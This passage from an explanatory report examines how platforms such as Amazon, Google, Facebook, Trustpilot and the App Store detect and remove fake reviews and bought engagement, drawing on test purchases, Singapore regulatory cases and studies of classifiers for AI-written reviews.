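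### How much Amazon deleted, and how late

Amazon eventually deleted about 43% of the reviews on products whose sellers had recruited reviewers, compared with 23% on the comparison products. It took more than 100 days on average to delete a review, with a median of 53 days. Most recruitment campaigns had ended long before then.

The deleted reviews would have looked convincing to a shopper. They were about a fifth longer than the others and had nearly twice as many photos, and 98% came from verified purchases. Amazon must have used other evidence, perhaps the reviewers' accounts. Its deletions in the March 2020 purge were concentrated on particular reviewers rather than particular products.

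The 43% does not measure Amazon's recall, because these products also had genuine reviews and the researchers could not see fakes that Amazon had blocked before publication. The 23% is also hard to interpret, because some of the comparison products may have bought reviews elsewhere and some of the deletions may have been mistakes. The researchers also collected the comparison products' reviews later, from August 2020 to January 2021, when Amazon's policy may have been different.

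They did not see Amazon remove any of the products or ban their sellers for buying reviews. The products also kept their better search positions when Amazon deleted the fake reviews. Amazon has since promised the UK's competition regulator that it will penalise sellers who boost their ratings with fake reviews.

### Finding sellers through shared reviewers

The same researchers then tried to detect the sellers directly. In *Detecting fake review buyers using network structure*, He, Hollenbeck and colleagues (2022) linked any two products that had a reviewer in common. Products with fake reviews shared more reviewers than others did, as in Alma Economics' British data. One recruit might review a kettle, a phone charger and an electric toothbrush in the same month, all for refunds, so products whose sellers recruit from the same groups form tight clusters.

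The researchers trained classifiers on 80% of their products and tested them on the rest, giving each classifier a different kind of evidence.

| Evidence | Accuracy | Review buyers caught | Other products wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared reviewers | 82% | 80% | 16% |
| Ratings, timing and similar data | 81% | 75% | 14% |
| Review text | 77% | 56% | 7% |
| Images | 60% | 34% | 21% |
| All combined | 86% | 83% | 12% |

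Shared reviewers were the best single source of evidence, although data on ratings and timing did almost as well. Two network measures, the clustering coefficient and eigenvector centrality, were enough for 81% accuracy. A product's clustering coefficient is high when the products it shares reviewers with also share reviewers with one another. Its eigenvector centrality is high when it is connected to products that are themselves well connected. Text produced the fewest false alarms but missed 44% of the fake-review buyers.

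The classifier's real precision, the share of flagged products that had bought reviews, would depend on how many sellers buy them. Roughly 43% of the test products had bought reviews, and the combined classifier was right about 84% of the products it flagged. If only one product in twenty had bought reviews and the error rates stayed the same, precision would fall to about 27%. It might be somewhat higher in practice, because some products counted as wrongly flagged may have had bought reviews that the assistants didn't notice.

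He and colleagues also tried to find buyers without labels, among about 65,000 home and kitchen products. They sorted the products into 20 groups with similar characteristics. Two groups with only 3.4% of the products contained about 70% of the suspected buyers. This result is not fully independent evidence, because the researchers identified the suspects with their own classifier, which relied heavily on the network measures they had also used to form the groups.

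A seller's network of reviewers is harder to disguise than the text of their reviews. Reviewers can change their wording for free as soon as they learn which phrases look suspicious. But the seller can't choose which other products a recruit has already reviewed, and would have to find people who rarely sell reviews but still have credible accounts. Such people are scarce, so each fake review would cost more. The economic argument is sound, but the researchers did not test it against sellers who knew about the method and were trying to avoid it.

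Yelp's filter tends to trust people who have written many reviews, but in the refund trade, most of a person's reviews may be paid for. Network evidence can also help reveal this by linking the person to other products whose sellers recruit reviewers.

### One-star fakes on the App Store

*Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms* (Gu, Cao and Fang, 2026) finds that fake reviews can raise a product's ranking even when they attack it. The study covers every app that appeared at least once among the top 1,500 in China's App Store between November 2018 and October 2019, a total of 40,570 apps and 58 million reviews. Apple had filtered out about 10% of the reviews. The researchers classified these with help from a large language model and judged 86% of them, about five million, to be manipulated.

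Doubling the number of five-star fake reviews was associated with an 11.1% improvement in an app's ranking within a week, or 82 places. Doubling one-star fakes was associated with a 9.2% improvement, or 68 places, so if rivals posted them to damage the app, they apparently helped it.

Gu and colleagues think this happened because users could recognise the negative fakes, which were worded more distinctively than the positive ones. The positive fakes closely resembled genuine reviews. Users may have ignored the fake complaints, but the extra reviews still made the app more visible. The effects were weaker for paid apps, for apps other than games, and for apps from larger developers. The researchers attribute this to users looking more closely when more is at stake.

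The fakes' effect on rankings turned negative after about a month, as Apple removed them. The full correction could take up to six months.

The researchers observed these fakes rather than posting them, so they could not control which apps received them. Worried competitors may post one-star fakes about an app because it is already climbing the chart, and the fakes would then accompany its rise without causing it. A developer might also buy fakes and advertising in the same week. Gu and colleagues used instrumental variables to deal with such problems. These are variables that change the number of fakes but affect the ranking in no other way, and the method uses only the variation in fakes that they produce. The result depends on the assumption that they have no other effect on the ranking.

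Like the Yelp studies, this one counts as genuine any fakes that the filter missed. The results for one-star fakes may not apply to a site such as Yelp, where each review changes a visible average and a small restaurant can lose half a star. The rankings also don't show how many downloads an app gained, since a move of 68 places may mean far more downloads near the top of the chart than in the middle.

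### Why speed can matter more than accuracy

In the net-gain formula, g × t − c − q × F, t is the time a fake stays up. Amazon's measured removal delays suggest that fakes often stayed up long enough to earn everything they were going to earn.

For the kettle that costs $15 to make, one fake review costs $19.40 and the seller earns $8 on each extra sale. Suppose the review brings in one extra sale a week for four weeks and then has no effect, roughly as the rating increases did, and the seller faces no penalty. The seller earns $32 from the extra sales, for a profit of about $12.60 after the cost of the review. Removing the review on day 53, the median in the Amazon study, doesn't reduce that profit because the extra sales have already stopped.

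Two hypothetical detectors show what this means for a platform.

| | Fakes removed | Time to removal | Average income per fake | Seller's net gain per fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow detector | 95% | 53 days | $32.00 | $12.60 |
| Fast detector | 60% | 3 days | $14.90 | −$4.50 |

The slow detector has much higher recall, but the seller makes the same profit as with no detector. Buying fakes would still be profitable even if it eventually caught all of them. The fast detector misses four fakes in ten but still makes buying them unprofitable. At that speed, catching about 45% of fakes would be enough to make the seller lose money on average.

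Late removal still corrects the rating for future customers and gives engineers better examples for training the next classifier. Acting quickly leaves the detector with less evidence. A recruit's connections to other products only become visible after they have reviewed several of them, so a platform that requires a decision within three days may delete more honest reviews. It could instead leave a doubtful review out of the star rating until it has more evidence, which would harm an honest reviewer less than deletion.

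Fast detection also may not deter sellers with large margins. If the kettle cost only $9 to make, each fake would still earn the seller about $13 in profit under the fast detector, so the platform would need to add a penalty. He and colleagues recommend lowering the search ranking of products from sellers suspected of buying fakes, which could cancel the gain. They prefer this to a ban because some accusations will be wrong, and because sellers might buy fakes for a rival to get it banned. Lower rankings would create the same temptation, although the rival would lose less.

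On the App Store, the weekly gain g seems to change over time. An app gains from fakes in the first weeks and then loses as Apple removes them. Those losses matter to a developer who expects to be in business next year, but not to one who wants a quick burst of downloads before abandoning the app.

### Amazon's enforcement figures

Amazon reported that it blocked more than 200 million suspected fake reviews before publication in 2020 (*Creating a trustworthy reviews experience*), more than 250 million in 2023 (Amazon, 2024) and more than 275 million in 2024. For 2025, Amazon claims only "hundreds of millions" in its latest report, which was covered in iPhone in Canada's *Amazon Seized 15 Million Fake Products Last Year* (22 April 2026), so outsiders can't tell whether the total rose or fell.

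Amazon has also taken legal action against the brokers who organise the trade in fake reviews, 115 of them in two years by its own account. More than 40 brokers and related websites stopped operating in 2024 because of its lawsuits. In 2025 its legal actions shut down more than 100 websites, but that figure includes sites used for other scams.

A fake blocked before publication spends no time online, so these efforts may have made the trade much less profitable than it was in 2020. But the totals exclude the fakes that got through, and Amazon does not report with them how long such fakes stayed up. Amazon also earns a commission when a fake review leads to a sale. Canada's Competition Bureau is examining whether the company has a "business interest" in leaving fakes on its site, according to Osborne, but the bureau has made no finding against Amazon.

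### What outsiders can still check

Shoppers could once check a product's reviews with Fakespot or ReviewMeta, two free analysis services. The software company Mozilla bought Fakespot in 2023 and closed it on 1 July 2025, saying it "didn't fit a model we could sustain". ReviewMeta went offline at the start of 2026 without an official comment, according to WoodCentral's *The deceptive world of “Best Buyers Guide” sites*. When staff at the Colonie Library, an American public library, tried ReviewMeta, the site still loaded but could not find any of the products they entered. Several other free checkers had also stopped working.

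Amazon has made its reviews harder to collect with software. TechSpot's *Amazon blocked some shoppers from seeing reviews* (2026) describes how Amazon's safeguards against automated copying sometimes restrict real customers too. Affected shoppers could see only eight reviews per product and could no longer sort or filter them. One had been checking low ratings for problems with a dehumidifier. Customers had to appeal and wait up to five business days for an answer. Amazon called the cases isolated but would not say how many people they affected.

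Researchers with enough public data can still identify many fake reviewers. *Leveraging Public Traces to Monitor Fake-review Campaigns* (Overgoor, Tosyali and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses only public information. It identified 92.2% of the reviewers whom the researchers had independently seen being recruited. Of the 100 most suspicious bursts of reviews it found, 87 were for products that had appeared in the Facebook groups. The other 13 may have been false alarms or come from products that recruited reviewers elsewhere.

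In a collection of Amazon reviews from 2023, the method flagged about one in eight five-star reviews from verified purchases as part of a suspicious pattern. Some of these may be genuine, because honest customers also review products whose sellers recruit reviewers. The method's 87% success rate applies only to the strongest cases, and it probably makes more mistakes on weaker ones.

A regulator could use this method to decide which sellers to investigate, and then demand the payment records that would settle the matter. It is less useful to shoppers, who can't download millions of reviews. The delay before Amazon deletes a review is even harder to measure from outside the company. He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio had to collect the same products' reviews repeatedly for months and note which ones disappeared. Amazon's restrictions now make this difficult, but Amazon could publish the median delay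 itself.

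## Test purchases: buying fake reviews and fake engagement to see what platforms catch

Platforms' removal counts leave out the fakes they missed, but investigators can measure how many get through by buying fakes themselves. They invent a business or publish harmless posts, pay a broker for reviews or likes, and count how many are still online days or weeks later. An invented business has never had a customer, so every review of it is fake. Unlike the Yelp researchers, the investigators therefore don't have to rely on the platform's labels.

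Security researchers call a page or account set up to receive fake engagement a honeypot. *Paying for Likes?* (2014) describes an early use on Facebook, where researchers bought likes for pages they had labeled as not real to keep genuine users away. *Measuring, Characterizing, and Detecting Facebook Like Farms* (2017) covers 13 honeypot pages, all named "Virtual Electricity", which the researchers left empty and checked every two hours for new likes. For *The Many Faces of Link Fraud* (2017), researchers created new Twitter accounts, bought followers for them from eight services, and counted every follower as fake.

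A purchase supplies the total that a recall calculation needs, at least for the fakes in the test:

recall on bought fakes = fakes blocked or removed / fakes submitted

Even with test purchases, the number of fake reviews submitted can be uncertain. If an investigator orders 100 reviews and 80 appear, the platform may have blocked the other 20, or the seller may never have posted them. Counting only the reviews that disappear after publication will understate recall, and counting every missing review as caught may overstate it.

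The method also can't measure precision, because the target has no honest reviews for the platform to remove by mistake. A site that deleted every review of every new business would get a perfect score.

### Gold Lion Labs

The consumer group Which? tested Facebook, Google and Trustpilot in May and June 2022 with an invented firm, Gold Lion Labs, that claimed to offer PCR tests. The news agency dpa reported the results on 30 July in The Star's *Online platforms failing to filter out fake reviews, says consumer group* (2022). Walsh reports in *Facebook, Google and Trustpilot fail to filter out fake reviews* that brokers were selling reviews for as little as £4. The broker Which? hired worked on all three platforms and claimed to have produced nearly 16,000 reviews for 570 customers.

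Facebook showed 19 five-star reviews of Gold Lion Labs within five days, 11 of them on a single day. Google showed 19 within a week. Trustpilot took up to three weeks to reach the same number, which gave the firm a score of 4.6, against the site's average of 3.6 for health consultants. Trustpilot may have blocked some reviews during that time, or the broker may have posted more cautiously there. Which? published the number of reviews that appeared but not the number it ordered, so its results can't be used to calculate recall.

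One of the Trustpilot reviews should have been easy to catch. Which? had suggested the wording to the broker, in French: "This is a fake company and fake reviews. Five stars!!!" Two accounts posted it within two days of each other. Trustpilot could have caught it by comparing new reviews or by having anyone who knew French read it. Its survival is stronger evidence of a weak detector than the survival of reviews that merely sounded like a satisfied customer.

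The reviewers' histories were suspicious too. The 19 Facebook profiles had also reviewed 168 other businesses, and all 19 had given five stars to the same Mexican restaurant in Oregon. One person had apparently used a mobile mechanic in west London, a wheel repair service in Texas and a bail bondsman in Connecticut. When Which? included the reviewers' friends, it found hundreds more pages with many reviewers in common. He et al. had found shared reviewers to be the best single sign of bought reviews on Amazon, and Which? found them on Facebook by reading public profiles. Facebook therefore had the evidence but either wasn't using it or wasn't acting on it.

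Some of the 168 businesses may not have bought reviews. Fake accounts may also praise businesses that never paid them, to look more like ordinary customers. A platform that penalised every business on the list would probably punish some innocent owners.

The platforms responded differently to the findings. Which? reported 29 fake reviewer profiles to Facebook, and Facebook removed 18 of them. It removed the rest only after more than a month and further pressure. The Gold Lion Labs page was still online when Walsh published. Meta, Facebook's owner, said it was investigating and had dedicated "extensive time and resources" to the problem. Google said its teams were investigating, removing content and blocking accounts. Trustpilot said its software had already identified several of the linked businesses. It deleted suspected fakes, restricted two businesses and sent the broker a cease-and-desist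 letter, after which the broker stopped selling Trustpilot reviews. Together, the three platforms removed more than a thousand reviews because of the investigation.

Detecting a suspicious business did not always stop it from benefiting. One of the fake reviewers had also praised a business that already had a Trustpilot warning for misleading behaviour. The business still scored 4.9, even though 91% of its five-star reviews came from people who had reviewed nothing else. Yelp's filter would probably have hidden many of these, because it tends to screen out reviews from newcomers.

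### What a bought review costs, and other tests

Which? had run two earlier tests that did record how many reviews it bought. In January 2021, it paid £108 for 20 Google reviews, or £5.40 each (Walsh, 2021, *Fake Google reviews boosting UK businesses*). Google deleted one, a recall of 5%, but one deletion in 20 is compatible with a true recall of up to about 25%. Even that range assumes 20 independent attempts, whereas a single seller supplied all the reviews, and Google might have caught many of them together if it had recognised the seller's accounts.

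*How fake reviews help boost businesses on Facebook* (Which?, 2021) describes a larger purchase for an invented decorating business, Patricia's Paintings. All 93 reviews that Which? bought appeared on the business's Facebook page. Ten reviews cost between about £6.50 and £99. About 97% of the reviewers' profiles were from Bangladesh, although some gave British home towns. Of the six profiles investigators examined closely, five used stock photos or other people's pictures.

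In 2024, two reporters at the Belgian newspaper De Standaard saw an offer of 100 reviews for €499, still around €5 each. A refund-for-review fake on Amazon costs much more, about $19.40 for the kettle in the earlier example, because someone has to buy the product. A builder or dentist could recover the cost of 20 reviews at £4 to £5 each from a single new customer.

For *We deden de test*, the reporters Snick and Huysmans (2024) invented a firm selling laser-engraved gifts. Google had rejected their first fake firm, a cupcake bakery, but approved this one in five minutes. They asked 20 colleagues to post reviews, and within two weeks the firm had 4.5 stars on Google and 4.2 on Trustpilot. Neither site refused or questioned any of the reviews. The reporters also requested a free sample review from a review seller, and it appeared on Google the same day.

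Most of this test measured something different from the British tests. The colleagues were real people using their own accounts, so a detector that looks for a broker's network of accounts would have had little to find. Their reviews were closer to the "boosting" by friends and staff that Tripadvisor finds. The only bought review was the free sample, and one review is far too few to estimate recall.

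Buying from commercial sellers introduces its own bias. Brokers whose reviews quickly disappear will lose customers, so those still in business when an investigator looks are probably better than average at getting fakes published. A platform could miss nearly all of their reviews and still stop most fake reviews written by amateurs.

These results are also old. In January 2025, Google promised the UK regulator better processes against fake reviews, and new British rules took effect that April, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). Trustpilot now removes far more reviews than it did in 2022. But Osborne reports that brokers have kept up as detection has improved. Singapore's competition regulator recently accused one provider of selling fake reviews to about 100 businesses, according to AsiaOne's *AI-generated reviews, paid Telegram reviewers* (2026). A new purchase on the same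 three platforms would show whether they now catch more of what brokers sell.

### Buying likes, comments and followers

Researchers have tested fake engagement more systematically. The NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, a NATO-accredited research organisation in Latvia, has bought it almost every year since 2019. For the latest round, its researchers set up 28 accounts on seven platforms between September and November 2025 (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026, *Social Media Manipulation for Sale*). They published 126 non-political posts and bought engagement for them from ten sellers. Over 30,000 fake accounts delivered about 17,600 comments, 37,800 likes, 16,000 shares and 27,700 views, as well as followers.

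Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues put the cost of the fake engagement at €252, or about a quarter of a cent per item. They give the same total for a separate test with advertisements, so one of the figures may be a mistake. The ten cryptocurrency payments they describe came to about $230, which suggests that the engagement was very cheap even if the first figure is wrong.

They then counted how much of it remained after four weeks. The table converts their results, and those of earlier rounds, into the percentage each platform removed. The last column gives the percentage of identified fake accounts that were gone five weeks after the purchase.

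| Platform | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2024 | 2025 | Accounts removed, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 26% | 17% | 18% | 38% | 57% | 82% |
| YouTube | 3% | 8% | 10% | 21% | 44% | 55% |
| VKontakte | not tested | 0% | 0% | 1% | 30% | 96% |
| Facebook | 3% | 1% | 1% | 7% | 21% | 39% |
| TikTok | 0% | 15% | 3% | 0% | 17% or 32% | 4% |
| Instagram | 8% | 4% | 0% | 1% | 16% | 22% |
| Bluesky | not tested | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0% | 55% |

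The study's table and text give different 2025 figures for TikTok. With either figure, the average for the six platforms included in both of the last two rounds rose from about 11% to just over 30%.

The last two columns differ sharply on some platforms. VKontakte, a Russian social network, removed 96% of the fake accounts but only 30% of the engagement, because likes and comments from deleted accounts stayed on the posts. Bluesky closed more than half of the accounts but left all of their engagement in place. Closing an account prevents it from being used for future customers, but customers who have already paid still benefit from the engagement that remains. Similarly, Amazon sellers kept their better search positions after Amazon deleted their fake reviews.

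The improvement since 2024 is large enough that it probably reflects better detection on at least some platforms, but the tests also changed. In the previous edition of the study, Bergmanis-Korāts and Haiduchyk (2024) bought about 24,000 items from six sellers for 44 posts, and they thought the small scale had probably helped them go unnoticed. The 2025 purchase was four times as large, and the average post received about 790 items instead of 550, which may have made the activity easier to spot. The researchers also checked on the accounts after five weeks rather than four.

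The tests included no genuine engagement, so they can't show how the improvement affected honest users. X, for example, may simply be deleting more borderline accounts, including some that belong to real people.

Four weeks is also a long time for a social media post, which most people see in its first few days. In 2025, sellers delivered about 76.5% of the orders within 72 hours, down from about 96% the year before. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues treat slower delivery as a sign of better defences. If they are right, slower delivery may matter more than the removals, because engagement that arrives after most people have seen the post is worth little to the buyer.

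These removal rates can't be applied to reviews. A like has no text to examine and requires no claim to have bought anything, and sellers deliver likes by the thousand from very cheap accounts. One review can add half a star to a restaurant's displayed rating, while one extra like rarely changes what people see, so a platform might reasonably spend more effort checking a review than a like.

### Prices as a measure of detection

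A customer could buy about 156,000 fake views on X for €10 in 2025. Comments cost several times as much as views or likes in the 2024 test, probably because they take more work. Fake accounts cost about one euro cent each on Instagram and X, and about 72 cents on VKontakte.

Prices are a second way to measure a detector's strength, and they don't depend on a single small order. When a platform keeps removing a seller's fake accounts, the seller has to replace them and will pass on the cost. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a standard package of likes, comments, views and followers was most expensive on X, which removed the most engagement, and cheapest on Bluesky, which removed none. Account prices had risen on every platform since 2024. But prices can mislead on their own. Demand also affects them, and X's fake accounts were among the cheapest even though X removed 82% of them.

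The researchers also bought ready-made advertising accounts on several platforms and used them to promote their posts. They got 206,234 views for €130, but many of the viewers may have been real people because the platforms' own advertising systems delivered the views. They then ordered fake comments on the advertisements. After three days, Instagram was showing more than three times the number ordered, X about a quarter, YouTube about a fifth, Facebook less than 1% and TikTok none. TikTok blocked all the fake comments in this test but removed hardly any fake accounts in the other, so its results may depend heavily on which part of the platform a test examines.

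As with Gold Lion Labs, the purchases revealed what else the accounts were doing. Most promoted cryptocurrency scams or ordinary businesses, but some spread political content. On X they reposted attacks on the EU's Digital Services Act, and on Facebook hundreds followed pages presenting themselves as Chinese news sources. Fake accounts may follow popular pages to look genuine, so this doesn't prove that anyone paid for that support. Still, a detector aimed only at political manipulation could overlook accounts that mostly advertise scams.

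### Would user reports have caught the fakes?

Trustpilot objected to the Belgian test because hardly any real consumers had visited the invented firm's page. The company told Snick and Huysmans that disappointed customers would normally complain or report suspicious reviews, and its software would then monitor the business more closely. The objection applies to every test in this section, because a harmless target has no angry customers. These tests therefore measure a platform's software and routine checks without much help from users.

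How much this matters depends on how platforms respond to reports, and the available evidence is discouraging. A sole trader told Walsh that 11 malicious reviews in 2021 had cut his Facebook rating from five stars to less than three overnight. Some came from the same profiles that later recommended Gold Lion Labs. His customers reported the reviews, but Facebook replied that they did not break its rules. Which? then asked Facebook to remove them, but it had done nothing a month later.

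A small business is especially vulnerable to this kind of attack. If Facebook simply averaged the ratings and all 11 reviews gave one star, he must have had ten reviews or fewer beforehand. A business with 100 five-star reviews would have dropped only to 4.6. At £4 a review, the attack would have cost £44.

Five weeks after their purchase, Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues reported a sample of the fake accounts to the platforms and waited five days. Facebook removed nearly a quarter of them, the highest share, while X removed 2.5% and VKontakte 2%. The figures for X and VKontakte may be low partly because both had already removed most of the fake accounts, and those left were probably harder to recognise. Even so, user reports would have added little on most platforms.

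Platforms responded more when researchers and journalists contacted them. TikTok, the only platform that discussed the 2025 results with Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues, removed the fake engagement from the posts they showed it but left it on their other posts. After Snick and Huysmans told Trustpilot about their test, their colleagues received emails saying that its fraud-detection software had flagged their reviews. In November 2025, Google removed fake one-star reviews of Philadelphia restaurants within hours after The Philadelphia Inquirer published *Google review scammers target some of Philly's top restaurants* (2025). Most business owners can't count on a newspaper story. The Star's *Small businesses face a new threat* (2025) describes a Los Angeles contractor who received a WhatsApp message from someone claiming to have an order to post 20 negative reviews of her business. Scammers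 use such threats to demand hundreds of dollars.

A regulator could settle Trustpilot's objection by buying more fake reviews from several brokers, having ordinary users report a randomly chosen half, and comparing how many of each half the platform removed and how quickly. It could also ask real customers to review real businesses and have users falsely report some of those reviews, to learn how often the platform deletes honest reviews because someone complained.

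## A Singapore fake-review service and the detection of AI-written reviews

On 30 September 2026, Singapore's consumer regulator, the Competition and Consumer Commission (CCS), announced a case against Reputifly, a digital marketing company much like the brokers in those test purchases. Reputifly had supplied fake reviews to about 100 businesses. According to The Business Times' *45 businesses, fake review provider taken to task over fabricated online reviews* (2026), the operator admitted generating the reviews, recruiting and paying people to post them, and taking steps to make them look authentic. It was the regulator's largest fake-review investigation by number of businesses.

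### One operator, about 100 customers

Reputifly sold its reviews in packages costing S$139 to S$219, AsiaOne reported. AI produced the text, and people recruited on the messaging app Telegram posted it for a fee. Customers also got a dashboard for managing their ratings. The service began in or before 2023 and covered Google, Facebook, Tripadvisor, Yelp, Trustpilot and Carousell, an online marketplace.

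Other sellers in Singapore charge by the review. CNA's *Sold for S$5 per post* (2026) found six businesses, among them a law firm, a funeral home and a private investigator, that had commissioned fake reviews from two suppliers. *Inside Singapore's fake review trade* (Rahman, 2026) describes listings at S$1 to S$2 per review. If Reputifly had charged S$5 per review, its packages would have held roughly 28 to 44 reviews, but its price per review may have been quite different.

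Reputifly still paid people to post reviews, even though AI had made writing them nearly free. This suggests that credible accounts were harder to get than convincing text, as in the refund-for-review trade on Amazon.

The first phase of the investigation covered 47 of the customers. Of these, 45 admitted buying fake reviews and agreed to stop, remove them, and display a public apology for six months on their websites and social media and at their premises. CCS is still investigating the other two, which would not accept its terms. Reputifly's operator also promised to stop and apologise, and volunteered to give the proceeds to charity.

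The Business Times lists no fine among the terms, so the penalty F in the net-gain formula is mainly embarrassment, which could still cost a law firm or a funeral home far more than S$219. CCS also raised q, the chance of a penalty, by asking other buyers and sellers to come forward and promising to look favourably on those who do so before it investigates them. A buyer who stays silent now risks the supplier confessing first.

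### What the replacement promise suggests

Reputifly promised to replace reviews that platforms removed, up to 30% of the number bought. The cap suggests that it expected to lose some reviews, but not most of them. An unlimited promise would have sounded better and cost it nothing if it expected almost no removals, and the capped promise would have left many customers short if most reviews were removed.

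Suppose a customer orders 20 reviews, for which the cap allows six replacements, and each review has the same independent chance of removal. More than six would disappear in about one order in 400 if that chance were 10%, one in 12 if it were 20%, and two in five if it were 30%. A seller that wanted few complaints would probably have set this cap only if it expected to lose well under 30% of its reviews.

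That inference is weak, though. Platforms often remove fake reviews in batches after recognising the accounts that posted them, so a seller with low average losses might still want protection against an occasional mass removal. The promise was also advertising from a business that made money by deceiving people.

Replacing lost reviews also reduces the effect of removals. The next table covers a hypothetical order of 100 reviews in which the platform removes replacements at the same rate as the originals and the seller replaces each lost review only once.

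| Share removed | Reviews posted in total | Removed | Left online |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 110 | 11 | 99 |
| 30% | 130 | 39 | 91 |
| 50% | 130 | 65 | 65 |
| 90% | 130 | 117 | 13 |

Removing 30% of the fakes would hardly have affected the customer, although the seller would have had to pay for more posts. Replacements also inflate removal counts. At a 50% removal rate, the platform could report 65 removals from an order for 100 reviews, compared with 50 without the guarantee.

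In AsiaOne's *Businesses apologise after consumer watchdog uncovers fake review operation* (2026), Harmony Funeral Care, one of the service's customers, apologises and says that four fake reviews were still visible on 30 September. It says it had reported all four to the platforms and replied publicly that they did not reflect real customers' experiences. The platforms may have had only a few days to act. But businesses usually ask platforms to remove criticism, so a business's request to delete its own praise is unusually good evidence that the praise is fake.

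If Reputifly's order records are complete, CCS could compare the reviews each customer bought with those still online and publish each platform's recall, the share of these fake reviews it caught. Unlike the invented firms that Which? used, Reputifly's customers were real businesses that also had honest reviews. If the platforms shared their removal logs, CCS could therefore also count how many honest reviews they had wrongly removed.

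### A customer who found her own name

CCCS's *Action Taken Against Lambency Detailing for AI-Generated Fake Reviews on Sgcarmart.com* (2025) describes Singapore's earlier AI case, in which a car-grooming business posted false five-star reviews for two years. A customer found a review under her name that she had not written. She complained, and CCCS opened an investigation in January 2025.

Seven more customers confirmed that reviews had appeared with their names, vehicle registration numbers and photographs of their cars, without their consent. Quantum Globe, the company behind Lambency, admitted using ChatGPT to tailor each review to the work it had done for that customer. Sgcarmart, the car-trading site that published the reviews, accepted them through a QR code and didn't require an account.

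These fakes would have passed many of the usual checks because the text was specific, the customers existed, and the cars had been in the workshop. Lambency's sales records would also have matched the reviews. Only asking the customers would have exposed the fakes, which is what the regulator did. The regulator also found, using algorithms, suspicious five-star reviews posted in bulk on certain dates, so Sgcarmart could probably have found a warning sign in its own data.

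CCCS's *Loft Home Furnishing Caught Posting Fake Customer Reviews* (2024) describes how an investigation of a furniture shop began in a similar way, after customers complained that glowing reviews with their initials had appeared on the shop's website without their knowledge.

Using real customers' identities is risky over time. If each customer has a 1% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one of 100 notices is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. Reputifly's use of paid posters avoided this risk. Someone who reads a bought restaurant review can't tell that the reviewer never ate there, so complaints will expose few fakes of that kind.

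Quantum Globe agreed to remove the confirmed fake reviews within eight working days, notify the customers whose details it had used between October 2024 and January 2025, and run a channel for reporting other fake reviews. Sgcarmart told the regulator that it was considering confirmation by text message or email.

### Can readers or language models spot AI-written reviews?

Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, tested whether AI-written reviews can be identified from their text alone. They took 25 Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products and had OpenAI's o1 model write 25 more, using instructions based on how real customers write. They then asked 288 adults in the UK to judge all 50, one at a time and in random order.

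The participants were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have scored 50%. They recognised 65.8% of the human reviews but only 35.8% of the AI ones. Those who were familiar with language models or felt confident did no better, though younger people did slightly better. Participants tended to be too suspicious of positive reviews, and they more easily mistook AI-written negative ones for human reviews, which could make false complaints about a rival especially damaging.

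These judgments would be useless for moderation. Participants called 34.2% of the human reviews fake, almost the same share as for the AI reviews. If AI wrote 10% of a site's reviews, it would have written about 10.4% of the ones participants flagged, barely more than in a random selection.

Meng and colleagues gave the same 50 reviews to seven language models, three times each.

| Judge | Accuracy | Human reviews recognised | AI reviews recognised |
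|---|---|---|---|
| People | 50.8% | 65.8% | 35.8% |
| ChatGPT-o1 | 50.0% | 100% | 1.3% |
| Grok-3 | 50.0% | 100% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 50.0% | 89.3% | 9.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 48.0% | 84.0% | 9.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | 48.0% | 86.7% | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.0% | 38.7% | 30.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 35.6% | 80.0% | 6.7% |

On average the models caught about 9% of the AI reviews. Grok-3 called every review human. The o1 model had written the AI reviews itself but identified one in just one of 75 attempts. (Gemma's overall score doesn't fit its other two figures, which imply an accuracy of about 43%.)

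The differences between models mean little. Random guessing on 50 reviews would usually score between 36% and 64%, and every model except Gemma falls within that range. The models also date from early 2025, and current ones are far more capable. Newer models may be better at detecting fakes, but sellers can also use them to write more convincing ones.

The task was also hard because the researchers had designed the AI reviews to resemble Amazon's and the models had no labelled examples to learn from. A platform could train a classifier on thousands of labelled examples.

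### How a trained classifier can score 99.98%

Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, trained a detector for AI-written reviews. They used six language models to generate 78,000 reviews of businesses and Google services, varying the prompts, tone, rating and writing style, and paraphrased some of the results. They then used these reviews to train RoBERTa, an older, smaller language model that researchers often adapt to sort text.

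On held-back reviews from familiar sources, the classifier achieved an F1 score of 99.98%. F1 combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

An F1 score of 99.98% means that for every 10,000 AI-written reviews caught, there are about four errors in total, counting both AI-written reviews missed and human reviews flagged as AI-written. F1 scores can't be compared directly with the accuracies in the table. Grok-3, for example, got an F1 of 67% for human reviews by labelling every review human.

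A classifier can be this accurate without any single giveaway in the text, by combining many weak clues. If the clues are independent, the odds that AI wrote a review are

odds after = odds before × L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₙ

where each L is how many times more often a clue appears in AI text than in human text. No reader would notice that a turn of phrase is 1.5 times as common in AI reviews. But twelve such clues multiply the odds by 1.5¹², or about 130. Real clues overlap, so each adds less than this, but tens of thousands of examples let a classifier find a great many of them.

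The clues depend on who or what produced the text. If a broker switches to a model that uses those phrases as often as people do, each L falls to 1 and the phrases no longer help the classifier tell AI reviews from human ones. Some clues may also come from how researchers assembled a collection. The AI reviews in the Amazon experiment averaged 66 words and the human ones 36. That difference was not statistically significant in such a small sample, but if it persisted in a large one, a classifier could rely on it without learning anything general about AI writing.

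The classifier performed worse when Schäfer and colleagues tested it on Reddit posts, news and film reviews from RAID, a benchmark for detectors of AI text. Mukherjee and colleagues saw a similar drop when they moved from hotel reviews written by paid workers to reviews on Yelp. The RAID test changed the kind of text as well as its source, so it may understate how well the classifier would handle restaurant reviews from an unfamiliar model.

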